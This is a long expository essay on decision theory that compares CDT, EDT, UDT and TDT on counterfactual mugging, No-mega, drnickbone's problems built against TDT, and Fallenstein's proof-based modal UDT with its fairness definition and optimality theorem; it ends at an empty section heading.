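The critics seem to be right. Suppose the chance of a fire is 0.5% and the homeowner values money in proportion to its amount. The policy is then worth 0.005 × $300,000 − $1,000 = $500 to her at the start of the year, and CDT, EDT and UDT agents all buy it. To match Nesov's problem, the insurer would have to send bills on 31 December only to people whose houses hadn't burned down, and compensate only the fire victims it predicted would have paid such a bill. CDT and EDT agents wouldn't pay. An agent can therefore make good decisions about real insurance and still refuse to pay Omega, so the fact that buying insurance is sensible doesn't show that paying Omega is.

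A story in the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging* comes closer, because the request for money arrives after the result. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets remain, one of which must win. The company calls at a woman's house while she is out, and her neighbour Bob buys one of the tickets for her. It loses, and Bob asks her for $100. One commenter thought that she clearly owes it. Others noticed that she has reasons to pay Bob that she would not have with Omega, since she will still live next to him and would like him to do such favours again. Both reasons count under CDT. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld the winnings from a friend he expected not to repay him. Nesov ruled out future dealings to remove such reasons, but they are nearly always present in everyday cases.

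### No-mega

The contributor had asked for a way to identify pathological problems, and an example from the earlier discussion of Nesov's post shows why that is difficult. A commenter called Caspian proposed a being named No-mega, which is as honest and as good at prediction as Omega. The agent makes no choice in this problem. No-mega works out what she would have done if Omega had asked her for $100 and she had never met No-mega, then gives her $10,000 if she would have refused and nothing if she would have paid.

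No-mega conceals nothing that could affect a decision, and its payments depend only on what the agent would do, just as Omega's do. Caspian then imagined a box that releases No-mega with probability p and otherwise releases Omega, which plays its usual game. The agent chooses her policy before she opens the box. Paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is therefore the better policy when

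(1 − p) × 4,950 > 10,000p,

which holds when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. (A commenter who did this sum in the thread got 9/29, or about 0.31, because he entered the $100 as a tenth of the prize.)

One commenter responded that an agent facing Omega knows that Omega exists and still has no reason to believe in No-mega. This would be a good answer from an agent who updates on what she sees, but such an agent has no reason to pay Omega. A UDT agent has to consider what her policy would earn in the cases where No-mega had come out of the box. The commenter later accepted this.

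Others suggested that No-mega cancels out, because one can just as easily imagine a third being that rewards people who would pay Omega. If that being is exactly as likely as No-mega and pays the same amount, the two cancel, and paying is the better policy as long as Omega has any chance of appearing. But the equality is an assumption about the agent's starting beliefs, and UDT doesn't supply it. One participant declined to commit either way. He didn't expect to meet either being, but he couldn't rule out fallible human versions of both.

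So two UDT agents can disagree about Nesov's problem without either making a mistake, if they assign different values to p. If p is 0.2, paying is worth $3,960 and refusing is worth $2,000. If p is 0.4, paying is worth $2,970 and refusing is worth $4,000.

Expectations of this kind can also affect everyday choices. For the walker with a forecast, the best policy is worth 8.6 and never taking the umbrella is worth 7. Suppose she believes there is one chance in a thousand that some being has predicted her policy and will give her 2,000 units if that policy is to leave the umbrella at home even after a wet forecast. Never taking it is now worth 7 + 2 = 9, so a UDT agent leaves it at home. A CDT agent with the same beliefs takes it when the forecast is wet, because its choice that morning cannot change the prediction. UDT's agreement with expected utility on ordinary problems does not protect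 the walker, because her beliefs make the problem no longer ordinary. If the being does not exist, a walker who follows UDT gets soaked on six out of every ten mornings with a wet forecast.

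## Timeless decision theory and the problems built to defeat it

Omega and No-mega both pay according to what an agent would do, and UDT gives no reason to treat one as a fair test and the other as a trick. Timeless decision theory (TDT), a close relative of UDT, comes with a rule about which problems should count. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, proposed judging a theory on problems whose payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, not on how she decides. Two years later, a critic described two problems that seem to obey this rule but on which TDT does worse than its rivals.

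A TDT agent chooses as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation that her decision carries out, a rule Yudkowsky states in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. She uses a causal diagram, as a CDT agent might, but adds a node for that computation and makes everything that runs the computation depend on that node. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the forecast depends on the computation, and she smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion doesn't. Two TDT agents also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

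### Which defeats count

Yudkowsky's main complaint about CDT is that a CDT agent who expected to face Newcomb's problem would want to rewrite herself to take only one box. He calls an agent "reflectively inconsistent" if she would prefer to have a different algorithm. But a suitable predictor can make any agent reflectively inconsistent. In his Alphabetical Box problem, box A contains a million dollars if and only if the predictor believes that the agent will choose by alphabetical order. An agent who could edit her own code would install the alphabetical rule for this problem, however badly it does on others.

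Doing worse than other people doesn't prove a mistake either. Yudkowsky replaces the smoking lesion with a gene that causes both throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among people without it. Carriers who chew gum die younger on average than people who avoid it, most of whom lack the gene, but they have still chosen correctly.

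He therefore restricts the contest to what he calls decision-determined problems. In such a problem, a step-by-step mechanism calculates the outcome. The mechanism may toss coins and store values, but the only property of the agent it may refer to is the choice she makes, or is going to make, in a decision she actually faces at some point in the problem. It may not refer to her algorithm, her genes or her name.

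The Alphabetical Box fails this test, because its predictor asks how the agent will choose. Someone who took box A after calculating expected utilities would find it empty, while an alphabetical chooser who took the same box would find a million dollars. Newcomb's problem passes, because its mechanism uses only the agent's choice, once when the predictor forecasts it and again when she makes it. (Nozick's original version fails on a technicality, which Yudkowsky points out. Nozick had the predictor leave the box empty for anyone she expected to decide by tossing a coin.)

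The test concerns the mechanism because past results can mislead. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who chose the first was ill for a week, and everyone who chose the second was ill for a month, so the outcome seems to depend only on the choice. But everyone who chose the second happened to have the same genotype, and people with the other genotype would have been ill for only a day.

The requirement that the agent actually face the decision excludes No-mega's game from the decision-determined problems, because No-mega pays according to how the agent would have answered a request she never receives. It also excludes the Pathological Decision Challenge, which depends on what she would have done with information she never gets. But it excludes counterfactual mugging too, because after heads Omega pays according to a choice it never asks her to make. The requirement therefore can't explain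 why anyone should pay Omega and ignore No-mega.

Yudkowsky also describes a narrower class, action-determined problems, whose mechanisms refer only to acts the agent has already performed. He holds that no agent can outperform a CDT agent on these problems, which include the umbrella problem. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, he imagines an agent called Gloria, who knows which outcome goes with each choice and picks the choice with the best outcome. He claims that nobody can systematically outperform Gloria on these problems, and that a TDT agent who fully understands such a problem will choose as Gloria does. If he is right, TDT should never lose on a fair problem.

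### A box filled by someone else's choice

In *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a LessWrong contributor called drnickbone set out to find a fair problem on which TDT loses. Unfair ones are easy to construct. In Discrimination, for example, Omega leaves the large box empty if it detects that the agent runs TDT and fills it otherwise. This is as unfair as the Alphabetical Box, and drnickbone includes it only as a contrast.

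In Problem 1, Omega, which is always truthful, presents the two boxes of Newcomb's problem. It says that before the agent arrived, it simulated an agent running TDT facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in the large box if the simulated agent took one box and left it empty if she took both. The small box holds $1,000 either way.

A TDT agent recognises that the simulation ran the same computation as she does. If that computation returns "take both", the large box is empty and she gets $1,000. If it returns "take one", she gets $1,000,000, so she takes one. A CDT or EDT agent, who runs a different computation, can work out that the simulated agent took one box. She concludes that the million is there and takes both boxes for $1,001,000. Omega can widen the gap by putting more in the small box. As the amount approaches $1,000,000, the other agents get almost twice as much as the TDT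 agent.

Omega never examines the person choosing. The boxes have the same contents whoever she is, and what she gets depends on which boxes she takes. TDT appears in the setup only as a program that Omega ran, not as a property of the person choosing. So the problem passes Yudkowsky's test as he wrote it, and it also seems to be action-determined.

Gloria would take both boxes, since that pays $1,000 more whatever Omega has put in the large one. But if TDT gave the same answer, the simulated agent would have taken both boxes too, and Omega would have left the large box empty. Everyone would then get at most $1,000. No rival would beat the TDT agent, but she would get $999,000 less than if TDT recommended taking only the large box. Yudkowsky's claim that TDT matches Gloria therefore either fails here or holds only with that loss.

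TDT also faces the charge of reflective inconsistency, since drnickbone asks whether a TDT agent who expected this problem would want to turn herself into a CDT agent. If Omega is going to simulate the original TDT program in any case, she gains $1,000 by changing. Yudkowsky makes the same argument against CDT, although a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem would gain $999,000 by changing.

### The box nobody picks

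Problem 2 has ten boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times to find the box the agent is least likely to take, and has put the money there. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the lowest-numbered one.

The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 10%, and the TDT agent's chance of winning can't be higher than that. She reaches 10% by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the money goes into box 1, and any other agent can work this out and always win by taking box 1. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent wins 1% of the time and the others still always win.

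This is fair in the plain sense that anyone who takes box 1 gets the money, including the one TDT agent in ten who picks it at random. A TDT agent can't win the money by resolving to take box 1, because the simulated agent would have resolved the same and Omega would have put the money in box 2.

Games that punish predictability are common. A commenter mentioned a thief guessing the combination of a safe, and guards guessing which escape route a fugitive will use. Choosing at random is the standard defence, and in the usual versions no other player could do better. Problem 2 adds a tie-break that lets everyone else work out where the money is. Another commenter suggested that Omega should have to estimate the probabilities from a sample of simulated choices. Chance would then determine which box had the lowest estimate, outsiders would no longer know where the money was, and everybody would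 win about 10% of the time. drnickbone replied that Omega could prove from the program that the probabilities are equal, or treat small differences in the sample as ties.

Problem 2 can be adapted to work against any theory. If Omega simulates CDT agents, they cannot do better than 10%. One commenter compared this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any suitable system of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truth unproved, and that adding that truth as an axiom produces a new system that leaves another truth unproved. Similarly, a designer can add the right answer for one of these problems to TDT, but Omega can then simulate the amended theory. Later work on agents that reason by proof made the argument formal. Problem 1 is less general. If Omega simulates a CDT agent there, the agent takes both boxes, so the large box is empty and nobody gets more than $1,000.

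### Whether TDT faces the same problem

Several commenters replied that a TDT agent doesn't face the same problem as agents using other theories. A CDT agent knows that she is not the agent Omega simulated, but a TDT agent might be. The TDT agent lacks that information because of the theory she runs, not because of anything she decides. Another participant agreed but added that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't capture this kind of unfairness.

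Whether the problem treats agents equally depends on what a TDT agent would have received by taking both boxes. On the causal view, the contents would have been the same and she would have received $1,001,000, like anyone else who took both. On TDT's view, the simulated choice would have changed with hers and she would have received $1,000. Taking both boxes then pays different agents different amounts, which makes the problem unfair. A defender of TDT can therefore consistently reject Problem 1, but only by relying on a view of what would have happened that CDT disputes, so fairness in this sense isn't a neutral test between the two theories.

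One proposed fix was to call a problem unfair whenever it involves simulating a particular decision theory, but the commenter who suggested it recognized that a computation can simulate TDT without being labelled as a simulation of it. Omega can also avoid naming TDT by choosing the simulated program at random from a stated range of programs.

Omega must also make the same announcement to the simulated agent, including the claim that it has already run a simulation. Either that claim is false, or the simulation contains another simulation, and so on without end. This looks like a fault in the presentation more than in the problem, since Omega could deduce the program's choice from its code without running it.

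### Alice and Bob

A TDT agent might do better if it differs slightly from the one Omega simulated. A commenter imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, with identical code except for a comment line containing the program's name. Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. When Alice plays, the simulation matches her exactly, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Bob sees that his comment line is different, works out that Alice takes one box, and takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

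drnickbone raised a worry about the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player can either keep $1,000 or have the bank pay $3,000 to the other player. If Alice and Bob recognise that they think alike, both give and each receives $3,000. If a difference as small as a comment line makes them treat their choices as separate, both keep and each has $1,000. TDT programs would then cooperate only with exact duplicates of themselves, and the theory would lose one of its chief attractions.

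The commenter replied that in the prisoner's dilemma, each program faces a partner with the same algorithm and a different comment line. Their situations mirror each other, so they give the same answer and can rely on doing so. In Problem 1, Alice faces a simulation of herself, while Bob faces a simulation of someone else. Bob can therefore treat Alice as a fellow reasoner in both cases and still notice that only the prisoner's dilemma puts her in the same position as him.

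This seems right for Alice and Bob, but in general a program must recognise when another program, perhaps written quite differently, will give the same answer to the same question, and it must do this before working out the answer. One participant gave the example of a TDT program that first converts every sum of money into yen. Its code is different, but it ought to count as the same for this purpose. The participant thought the general task extremely hard, but much easier when the two programs really are the same.

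The escape also does not help Alice. Each version of TDT has its own Problem 1, in which Omega simulates that exact version, so no single version does best on every fair problem. And Omega need not reveal whose code it used. In a follow-up, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, drnickbone discussed tricks like Bob's and noted that slight changes to the problem prevent them. If Bob knows only that the simulated program's choice matches his own with probability q, taking one box adds q × $1,000,000 to his expected winnings and costs him $1,000. He therefore takes one box whenever q is above one in a thousand, and any agent who knows that she is not the simulation does better than Bob.

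### The best I can do and the best anyone can do

In another variant, Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails. As before, Omega fills the large box if the simulated agent took one box. CDT and TDT agents are equally likely to be simulated, so the problem no longer singles out TDT.

The CDT agent takes both boxes, so the large box is empty after heads. The TDT agent takes one, since her choice decides what happens after tails and that is worth $500,000 on average, so the box is full after tails. She averages $500,000. The CDT agent averages $1,000 plus half of $1,000,000, which is $501,000. (The commenter who described the variant gave $500,500, which is a slip.)

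Each theory's average winnings depend on what both theories recommend:

| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| This theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| This theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A theory earns its followers $499,000 more by recommending one box than by recommending both, whatever the other theory recommends. TDT therefore does as well as it can given what CDT recommends, but it still finishes $1,000 behind. If TDT recommended both boxes to avoid losing to CDT, followers of each theory would get $1,000. One commenter concluded that CDT does not outperform TDT here in any sense that matters, because CDT makes an expensive mistake that costs its own followers less than it costs TDT's, though a causal decision theorist would not call taking both boxes a mistake.

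The commenter who described the variant thinks the important distinction is whether the best an agent can do is also the best that anyone can do, rather than whether the problem is fair. In problems like this one, the two are not necessarily the same. If that is right, TDT can't guarantee that nobody will ever beat it, even on problems that don't discriminate against it, though it may still make the best of its own position. Doing worse than another agent is then weak evidence of bad judgement. But this also weakens the argument that CDT must be wrong because one-boxers end up richer. Yudkowsky would have to return to the older dispute over whether the two-boxer could have had the million herself.

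### Where nobody simulates the agent

None of this makes a TDT agent worse at deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since the weather has no connection with the computation she runs. Yudkowsky argues that taking account of such connections has no obvious disadvantage, because it doesn't change how an agent handles problems that lack them. TDT loses Problems 1 and 2 only because Omega has modelled a TDT agent, so those losses don't affect his argument.

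But TDT, like FDT, depends on the agent correctly judging which connections exist. If she gives the $3,000 to a stranger because she wrongly believes that he reasons as she does, she loses the $1,000 she could have kept. A CDT agent can't make that mistake because she always keeps the $1,000. Small errors often do no harm, because a connection changes a TDT agent's choice only if it is worth more than what she would give up. In Newcomb's problem, if taking one box raised the chance of the million by only 0.0001, that would be worth $100, and a TDT agent would still take both boxes.

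Real people predict one another, though, and Yudkowsky thinks this happens often enough to matter. His example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert and promises to reward a passing driver once they reach town. In Yudkowsky's version, the driver is selfish. The rescue would cost her $20 and she hopes for $100, so she stops only if she expects him to pay. A CDT agent with no reputation to protect would not pay once he was safe, and he can't lie well enough to hide this from the driver. A commenter on drnickbone's post had faced a milder version several times, when he had no cash and needed a shopkeeper to believe that he would pay the next day.

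One commenter thought it better to ask how often an agent meets problems like Newcomb's and problems like drnickbone's than to ask which problems are fair. With a perfect predictor, TDT earns $999,000 more than CDT in Newcomb's problem, $1,000 less in Problem 1 and, on average, $900,000 less in Problem 2. TDT's gain from one encounter with Newcomb's problem would therefore offset its losses from 999 encounters with Problem 1, but from only slightly more than one with Problem 2. Nobody in the discussion had figures for how common any of these problems are.

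Here is an everyday situation similar to Problem 1. A farmer who is a good judge of character leaves eggs by the road with an honesty box because she can tell that the people of her village would pay even if nobody could find out whether they had. The eggs are worth $8 to each customer and cost $5. A villager who pays gains $3, and a passing stranger who takes them without paying gains $8. If the villagers were also people who would take the eggs without paying, they wouldn't gain $8, because the farmer would never have put any out.

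## Proof-based agents: a formal definition of fairness and what it guarantees

drnickbone argued in words that every decision theory loses on some fair problem. Turning the argument into a theorem requires exact definitions of "decision theory", "decision problem" and "fair". In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied them for agents that choose by looking for mathematical proofs. Her definitions confirm drnickbone's claim. They also lead to a guarantee, because for every fair problem there is a version of one such agent that gets the best outcome anyone can get.

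### Provability and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can prove, for example, that a + b always equals b + a. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so statements like "this program returns 1" and "this sentence has a proof" can be written as sentences of arithmetic. The notation □φ means that PA proves φ. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true. All the results below assume that PA proves only truths, which makes □(2 + 2 = 5) false.

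The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that provability in a fixed theory, unlike necessity or knowledge, has a unique and unproblematic meaning. That is useful in decision theory, where people disagree about what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

The arithmetic sentence ¬□(0 = 1) says that PA is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA can prove this sentence only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so it cannot rule out its own inconsistency.

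Löb's theorem, from the 1950s, generalises Gödel's result. If PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), then PA proves φ. PA therefore proves □φ → φ only for those φ that it proves anyway, even though □φ → φ means only that PA is right about φ.

To prove this, suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□φ, the statement that PA does not prove φ. But if PA does not prove φ, adding ¬φ to PA leads to no contradiction. The enlarged system thus proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So ¬φ contradicts PA, and PA therefore proves φ.

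*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies Löb's theorem to programs that read each other's code and then play the prisoner's dilemma once. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By its code, FairBot cooperates if φ is provable, and PA can verify this, so PA proves □φ → φ. By the theorem, PA then proves φ, so both copies cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev found this result, which is surprising because mutual defection would seem just as coherent.

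FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, because it needs a proof about what its opponent does and never compares the two programs' code. TDT programs had trouble recognising such partners.

### Modal UDT

In Fallenstein's setting, the agent and its surroundings, called the universe, are both programs. The universe can run the agent to determine what it does. The agent has the universe's code but has to reason about it by proof, because if the agent ran the code, the universe would run the agent, which would run the universe, and so on without end.

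The agent's code determines what it will do, so asking what would happen if it did something else means supposing a logical impossibility. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider two ways to make sense of such suppositions, proof search and graphical models. An agent using proof search looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome" and never has to describe an impossible world.

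Slepnev proposed the version now known as modal UDT. "Modal" refers to the box, which logicians classify as a modal operator. The agent has a numbered list of acts and a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst, and it works as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome. For each act in order, check whether PA proves "if I take this act, I get this outcome". Take the first act for which it does, and stop.
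2. If there is no such act, do the same for the next-best outcome, and so on down the list.
3. If no act passes for any outcome, take act 1.

Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as a program that runs the agent twice, once to decide whether to fill the large box and once to see which boxes the agent takes. PA proves from the code that act 1, taking one box, yields $1,000,000 and that act 2, taking both, yields $1,000.

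Modal UDT first looks for a way to get $1,001,000. PA could prove that act 1 yields $1,001,000 only if it also proved that the agent doesn't take act 1, since a false assumption implies anything. But if the agent found a proof that act 1 yields $1,001,000, it would take act 1, and PA would have proved something false. The same reasoning rules out a proof for act 2. The agent then looks for a way to get $1,000,000, finds a proof that act 1 yields it, and takes one box.

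Because the agent searches from the top down, it never acts on a misleading proof. If it takes an act because PA proves that a certain outcome follows, that outcome does follow. Misleading proofs about acts it does not take can still do damage, as in a version of the choice between five and ten dollars.

Modal UDT is an idealisation, because no computer can check in general whether a sentence has a proof. Slepnev's agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always gives the correct answer.

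### Fairness as a formula

Fallenstein defines a decision problem as a list of formulas, one for each outcome. Each formula gives the condition for its outcome to occur. The formulas are built from the letters a₁, a₂ and so on, which stand for "the agent takes act 1", "the agent takes act 2" and so on, using "and", "or", "not" and the box. It must be provable that exactly one of the formulas is true.

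A decision theory is a similar list, with one formula for each act and letters that stand for the outcomes. Here every letter must be inside a box, because the agent can use only what it can prove about the outcomes.

Under these definitions, every theory takes exactly one act in every problem, even though the act depends on the outcomes and the outcome depends on the act. Some circular conditions have no solution, such as "p is true if and only if p is false", and others have two, such as "p is true if and only if p is true". But *A primer on provability logic* explains that a condition has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, if p appears only inside boxes on its right-hand side. For example, "p is true if and only if p is provable" makes p true, by Löb's theorem, and "p is true if and only if p is not provable" gives Gödel's sentence, which is true but unprovable. The boxes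 in a decision theory guarantee a single solution in the same way.

A problem is provably extensional if PA can prove, for any two agents, that they get the same outcome if they take the same act. Fallenstein writes this as

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a and b are the two agents' acts, P(a) and P(b) are their outcomes, and ↔ means "is the same as". A problem always meets this condition if its formulas mention the agent's act only outside boxes.

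Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem meets the definition of fairness, because anyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and anyone who takes both gets $1,000. No agent gets $1,001,000, so a causal decision theorist would say that the answer is built into the formalism. It compares agents, each with the prediction made about it, and doesn't include the possibility that a given agent could have taken both boxes while the prediction stayed the same.

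Suppose the predictor fills the large box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. Two agents show that this problem is not extensional. The first always takes one box. The second queries the oracle about whether PA proves a contradiction, then takes both boxes if it does and one box if it doesn't. PA is consistent, so both agents take one box. But PA can prove this only about the first agent, because proving it about the second would amount to proving that PA is consistent. The first agent therefore gets $1,000,000, and the second gets an empty box.

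So fairness in this sense depends on whether a problem runs the agent or predicts it by proof. This definition matches Yudkowsky's idea that payoffs should depend only on what the agent does, and it gives a definite answer in cases where his wording was ambiguous.

### Building an evil problem

Fallenstein calls problems like drnickbone's "evil", and she constructs one for any decision theory with at least two acts and two outcomes. The theory that an evil problem targets is called its "victim".

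She begins with a rule that compares the agent's act with a reference act, and gives the best outcome if they differ and the second-best if they match. Next she asks what the victim would do under this rule if the reference act were the victim's own act. The question is circular, but it has exactly one answer because the letters in the victim's formulas are inside boxes. Finally she writes that answer into the rule as a constant reference act. In the finished problem, the constant satisfies the condition that defines the victim's act. Only one act can satisfy that condition, so the victim matches the reference act and gets the second-best outcome.

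The problem is extensional because the reference act is the same whoever plays. The player's own act appears only in the comparison, outside any box.

Consider the case where the victim is modal UDT and there are only two acts and two outcomes. PA proves that the victim matches the reference act, so it proves that the victim gets the second-best outcome. The victim first looks for a proof that act 1 yields the best outcome. Such a proof would have to rest on a proof that the victim doesn't take act 1, but finding it would make the victim take act 1, so no such proof exists. There is none for act 2 either. The victim then looks for a proof that act 1 yields the second-best outcome, and finds one because PA already proves that the victim gets that outcome. It therefore takes act 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes act 2, without any reasoning, gets the best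 one.

Fallenstein distinguishes two ways to judge whether modal UDT would have done better by taking act 2. One is to replace it with a different program that takes act 2, in which case the reference act stays at 1 and the replacement wins. The other is to suppose that modal UDT itself had taken act 2. The reference act would then have been 2 as well, and modal UDT would still have come second. The two comparisons correspond to the old disagreement over which outcomes count as achievable. Her definition of fairness uses the replacement.

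### Coin tosses and longer thinking

One reply to the evil problem was to let the agent choose using randomness hidden from the problem. Suppose the victim takes each of two acts with probability one half, and the problem compares the player with a simulated victim that tosses its own coin. Every player, including the victim, then differs from the simulation half the time. Fallenstein answered with drnickbone's ten-box problem, where a victim that chooses at random still does worse than rivals who can work out where the prize is.

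Paul Christiano, a co-author of the prisoner's dilemma paper, did not think this showed a defect in UDT. A CDT agent who wins the prize has to work out what the UDT agent would do, so it has to think strictly longer than the UDT agent does. The problem therefore sets the UDT agent a computational question that is slightly too hard for it, and it is unsurprising that an agent that thinks longer does better. He thought the CDT agent won because it knew something the UDT agent didn't, not because it was wiser, since the UDT agent could do equally well if someone told it what the CDT agent had decided.

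Christiano's remark about thinking time fits the rivals that calculate, but not the program that always takes act 2, which calculates nothing. That program wins because its built-in act happens to be right, and it would come second in an evil problem whose victim takes act 2. Christiano's remark about telling the agent something fits this case better, because modal UDT would also take the rewarded act if it knew which one that was.

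### The guarantee

Fallenstein's optimality theorem makes that remark precise. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence that, when added to PA as an axiom, lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent can get on that problem.

An extensional problem amounts to a table with one outcome for each act. We write the whole table as a single sentence, and this is the sentence we add to PA. Let i be the first act in the list that yields the best outcome in the table.

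Modal UDT can now prove that act i yields this outcome. By extensionality, if it takes act i, it gets the same outcome as a program that always takes act i, and the new axiom specifies that outcome.

We still have to show that the search doesn't stop earlier at a different act. If PA with the new axiom proved that some act yields a better outcome, the agent would take that act. The axioms are all true, so it would get that outcome, but the table contains nothing better. If the search instead stopped at an earlier act with the same outcome, that act would also yield the best outcome in the table, contrary to the choice of i. So modal UDT takes act i.

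For the evil problem above, the table assigns the second-best outcome to act 1 and the best to act 2. With this table as an axiom, modal UDT takes act 2 and wins.

Two later improvements weaken the objection that adding the table as an axiom gives the agent the answer. Christiano suggested the first, which removes the need for the whole table, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves it. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory if modal UDT's axioms are true and suffice to prove which act the rival takes and which outcome it gets.

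The agent needs to know the rival's outcome as well as its act. Christiano mentioned a version of Newcomb's problem that shows why. Omega fills the large box with a probability equal to the chance that a UDT agent would take one box after hearing that the CDT agent takes both. A UDT agent that has heard this is the one Omega simulated, so it takes one box, and the CDT agent finishes $1,000 ahead.

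Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found the second improvement, which removes the need for a special axiom for each problem. Besides ¬□(0 = 1), there is a series of stronger claims: PA does not prove that it is inconsistent, PA does not prove that it proves that it is inconsistent, and so on. All are true if PA proves only truths. Any sentence built only from boxes and logical connectives, with no letters, becomes provable or refutable once we add a strong enough claim from this series. The table for a problem is a sentence of this kind, so modal UDT can work it out given a strong enough consistency axiom.

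The evil problem for modal UDT with plain PA illustrates this. A calculation in provability logic shows that the victim takes act 2 if and only if PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Neither PA nor PA with the axiom ¬□(0 = 1) can disprove that possibility. PA with the next axiom in the series, ¬□□(0 = 1), proves that the victim takes act 1. A copy of modal UDT that has this axiom concludes that act 2 yields the best outcome and takes it, without needing to be told anything about this particular problem.

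### An axiom for each problem

The theorem shows that for every fair problem there is a good enough axiom. But no single axiom is good enough for every fair problem, because fixing the axioms fixes a decision theory, and each such theory has its own evil problem. For example, the agent that won above by using ¬□□(0 = 1) comes second in the evil problem built around it, although a version with a stronger axiom would win there.

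In the same way, every whole number has a larger one, but none is larger than all the others. A designer who knows which problem the agent will face can choose strong enough axioms. Otherwise, the designer has to choose axioms of some particular strength and accept that certain fair problems require stronger ones.

Strengthening an agent's axioms as it runs would not help. "Escalating" modal UDT adds another consistency axiom each time a proof search fails. But it runs a fixed number of searches, so it still fits Fallenstein's definition of a decision theory and, like any other decision theory, has an evil problem.

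The extra axiom adds nothing on ordinary problems where the universe is a program that takes the agent's act and calculates the payoff in a finite number of steps, without depending on what is provable. PA can prove the result of any finite calculation, so it already proves which payoff follows from each act. Modal UDT with plain PA therefore gets the best available outcome on every problem in this class, which is the ambitious kind of guarantee. The class includes Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent, as long as the agent's answer enters the calculation only as a given act.

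The formalism has no probabilities, but the umbrella problem also fits if we treat each gamble as an outcome and rank gambles by expected utility. Taking the umbrella then leads to the outcome worth 8 and leaving it leads to the outcome worth 7, so modal UDT takes the umbrella. This agent already has the chance of rain and the program that turns acts into gambles, so the theorem doesn't cover a walker who has to find out how often it rains.

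Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares proved a version of the result for agents that search only proofs up to a certain length, though the details are more complicated. This makes the infinite search for proofs less of an obstacle, but it does not show that a search of practical length would find the proofs needed in a complicated everyday problem.

### Two universes that no theory can win

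The guarantee fails when the problem involves predicting the agent's action by proof. Patrick LaVictoire showed this with two simple universes. Each has a good outcome and a bad one, and the agent can take an action called a or not take it.

- In universe 1 the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes a.
- In universe 2 the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent does not take a.

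No modal decision theory wins in both universes, even though it has the code of whichever universe it is in. Winning in only one is easy, since a program that always takes action a wins in universe 1 and one that never takes it wins in universe 2.

This follows from Gödel's theorem. A theory of this kind responds only to facts about what is provable. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the theory would make the same choice in both universes. Suppose that choice were to take a. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, the theory takes a". If PA also proved that the theory does not take a in universe 2, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do. So the theory loses in universe 2. If the choice were instead not to take a, the theory would lose in universe 1 by the same argument.

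Modal UDT, with *a* as its first action, wins in universe 1. In universe 2 it refrains from *a*, as the universe seems to require, but it still gets the bad outcome because the predictor relies on PA, which can't prove that the agent will refrain. LaVictoire said this made him unhappy with the name "modal UDT", since the agent doesn't do what people expect of an updateless theory.

A stronger predictor does not appear to solve the problem. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. A comment in the discussion of *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* claims that a theory can win in both universes if they use PA+100, by doing one thing when its search for a proof succeeds and another when it fails. This appears to be mistaken, because the theory would have to act differently in the two universes, and PA+100 would have to prove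 that it does. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, both universes would be good, and the theory could not tell them apart. Proving that the theory acts differently would therefore prove that PA+100 is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA+100 cannot prove this if it is consistent.

LaVictoire had also conjectured that a strong enough system could always predict escalating modal UDT, and that the agent would do well in simple universes that relied on those predictions. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both claims with small universes with payoffs of 0, 5 or 10. In one of them, the escalating agent does worse than a program that always takes the same action.

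These failures are more worrying for everyday life than the evil problems. The farmer with the honesty box judges whether a villager will pay by reasoning from what she knows about him, not by running a copy of him. Lenders, employers and rivals reason the same way. They don't search for proofs in PA, so LaVictoire's argument doesn't apply to them directly. Fallenstein's guarantee doesn't apply either, because it covers only problems that depend on what the agent does, not on what someone can establish about it.

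### FairBot and the common cold

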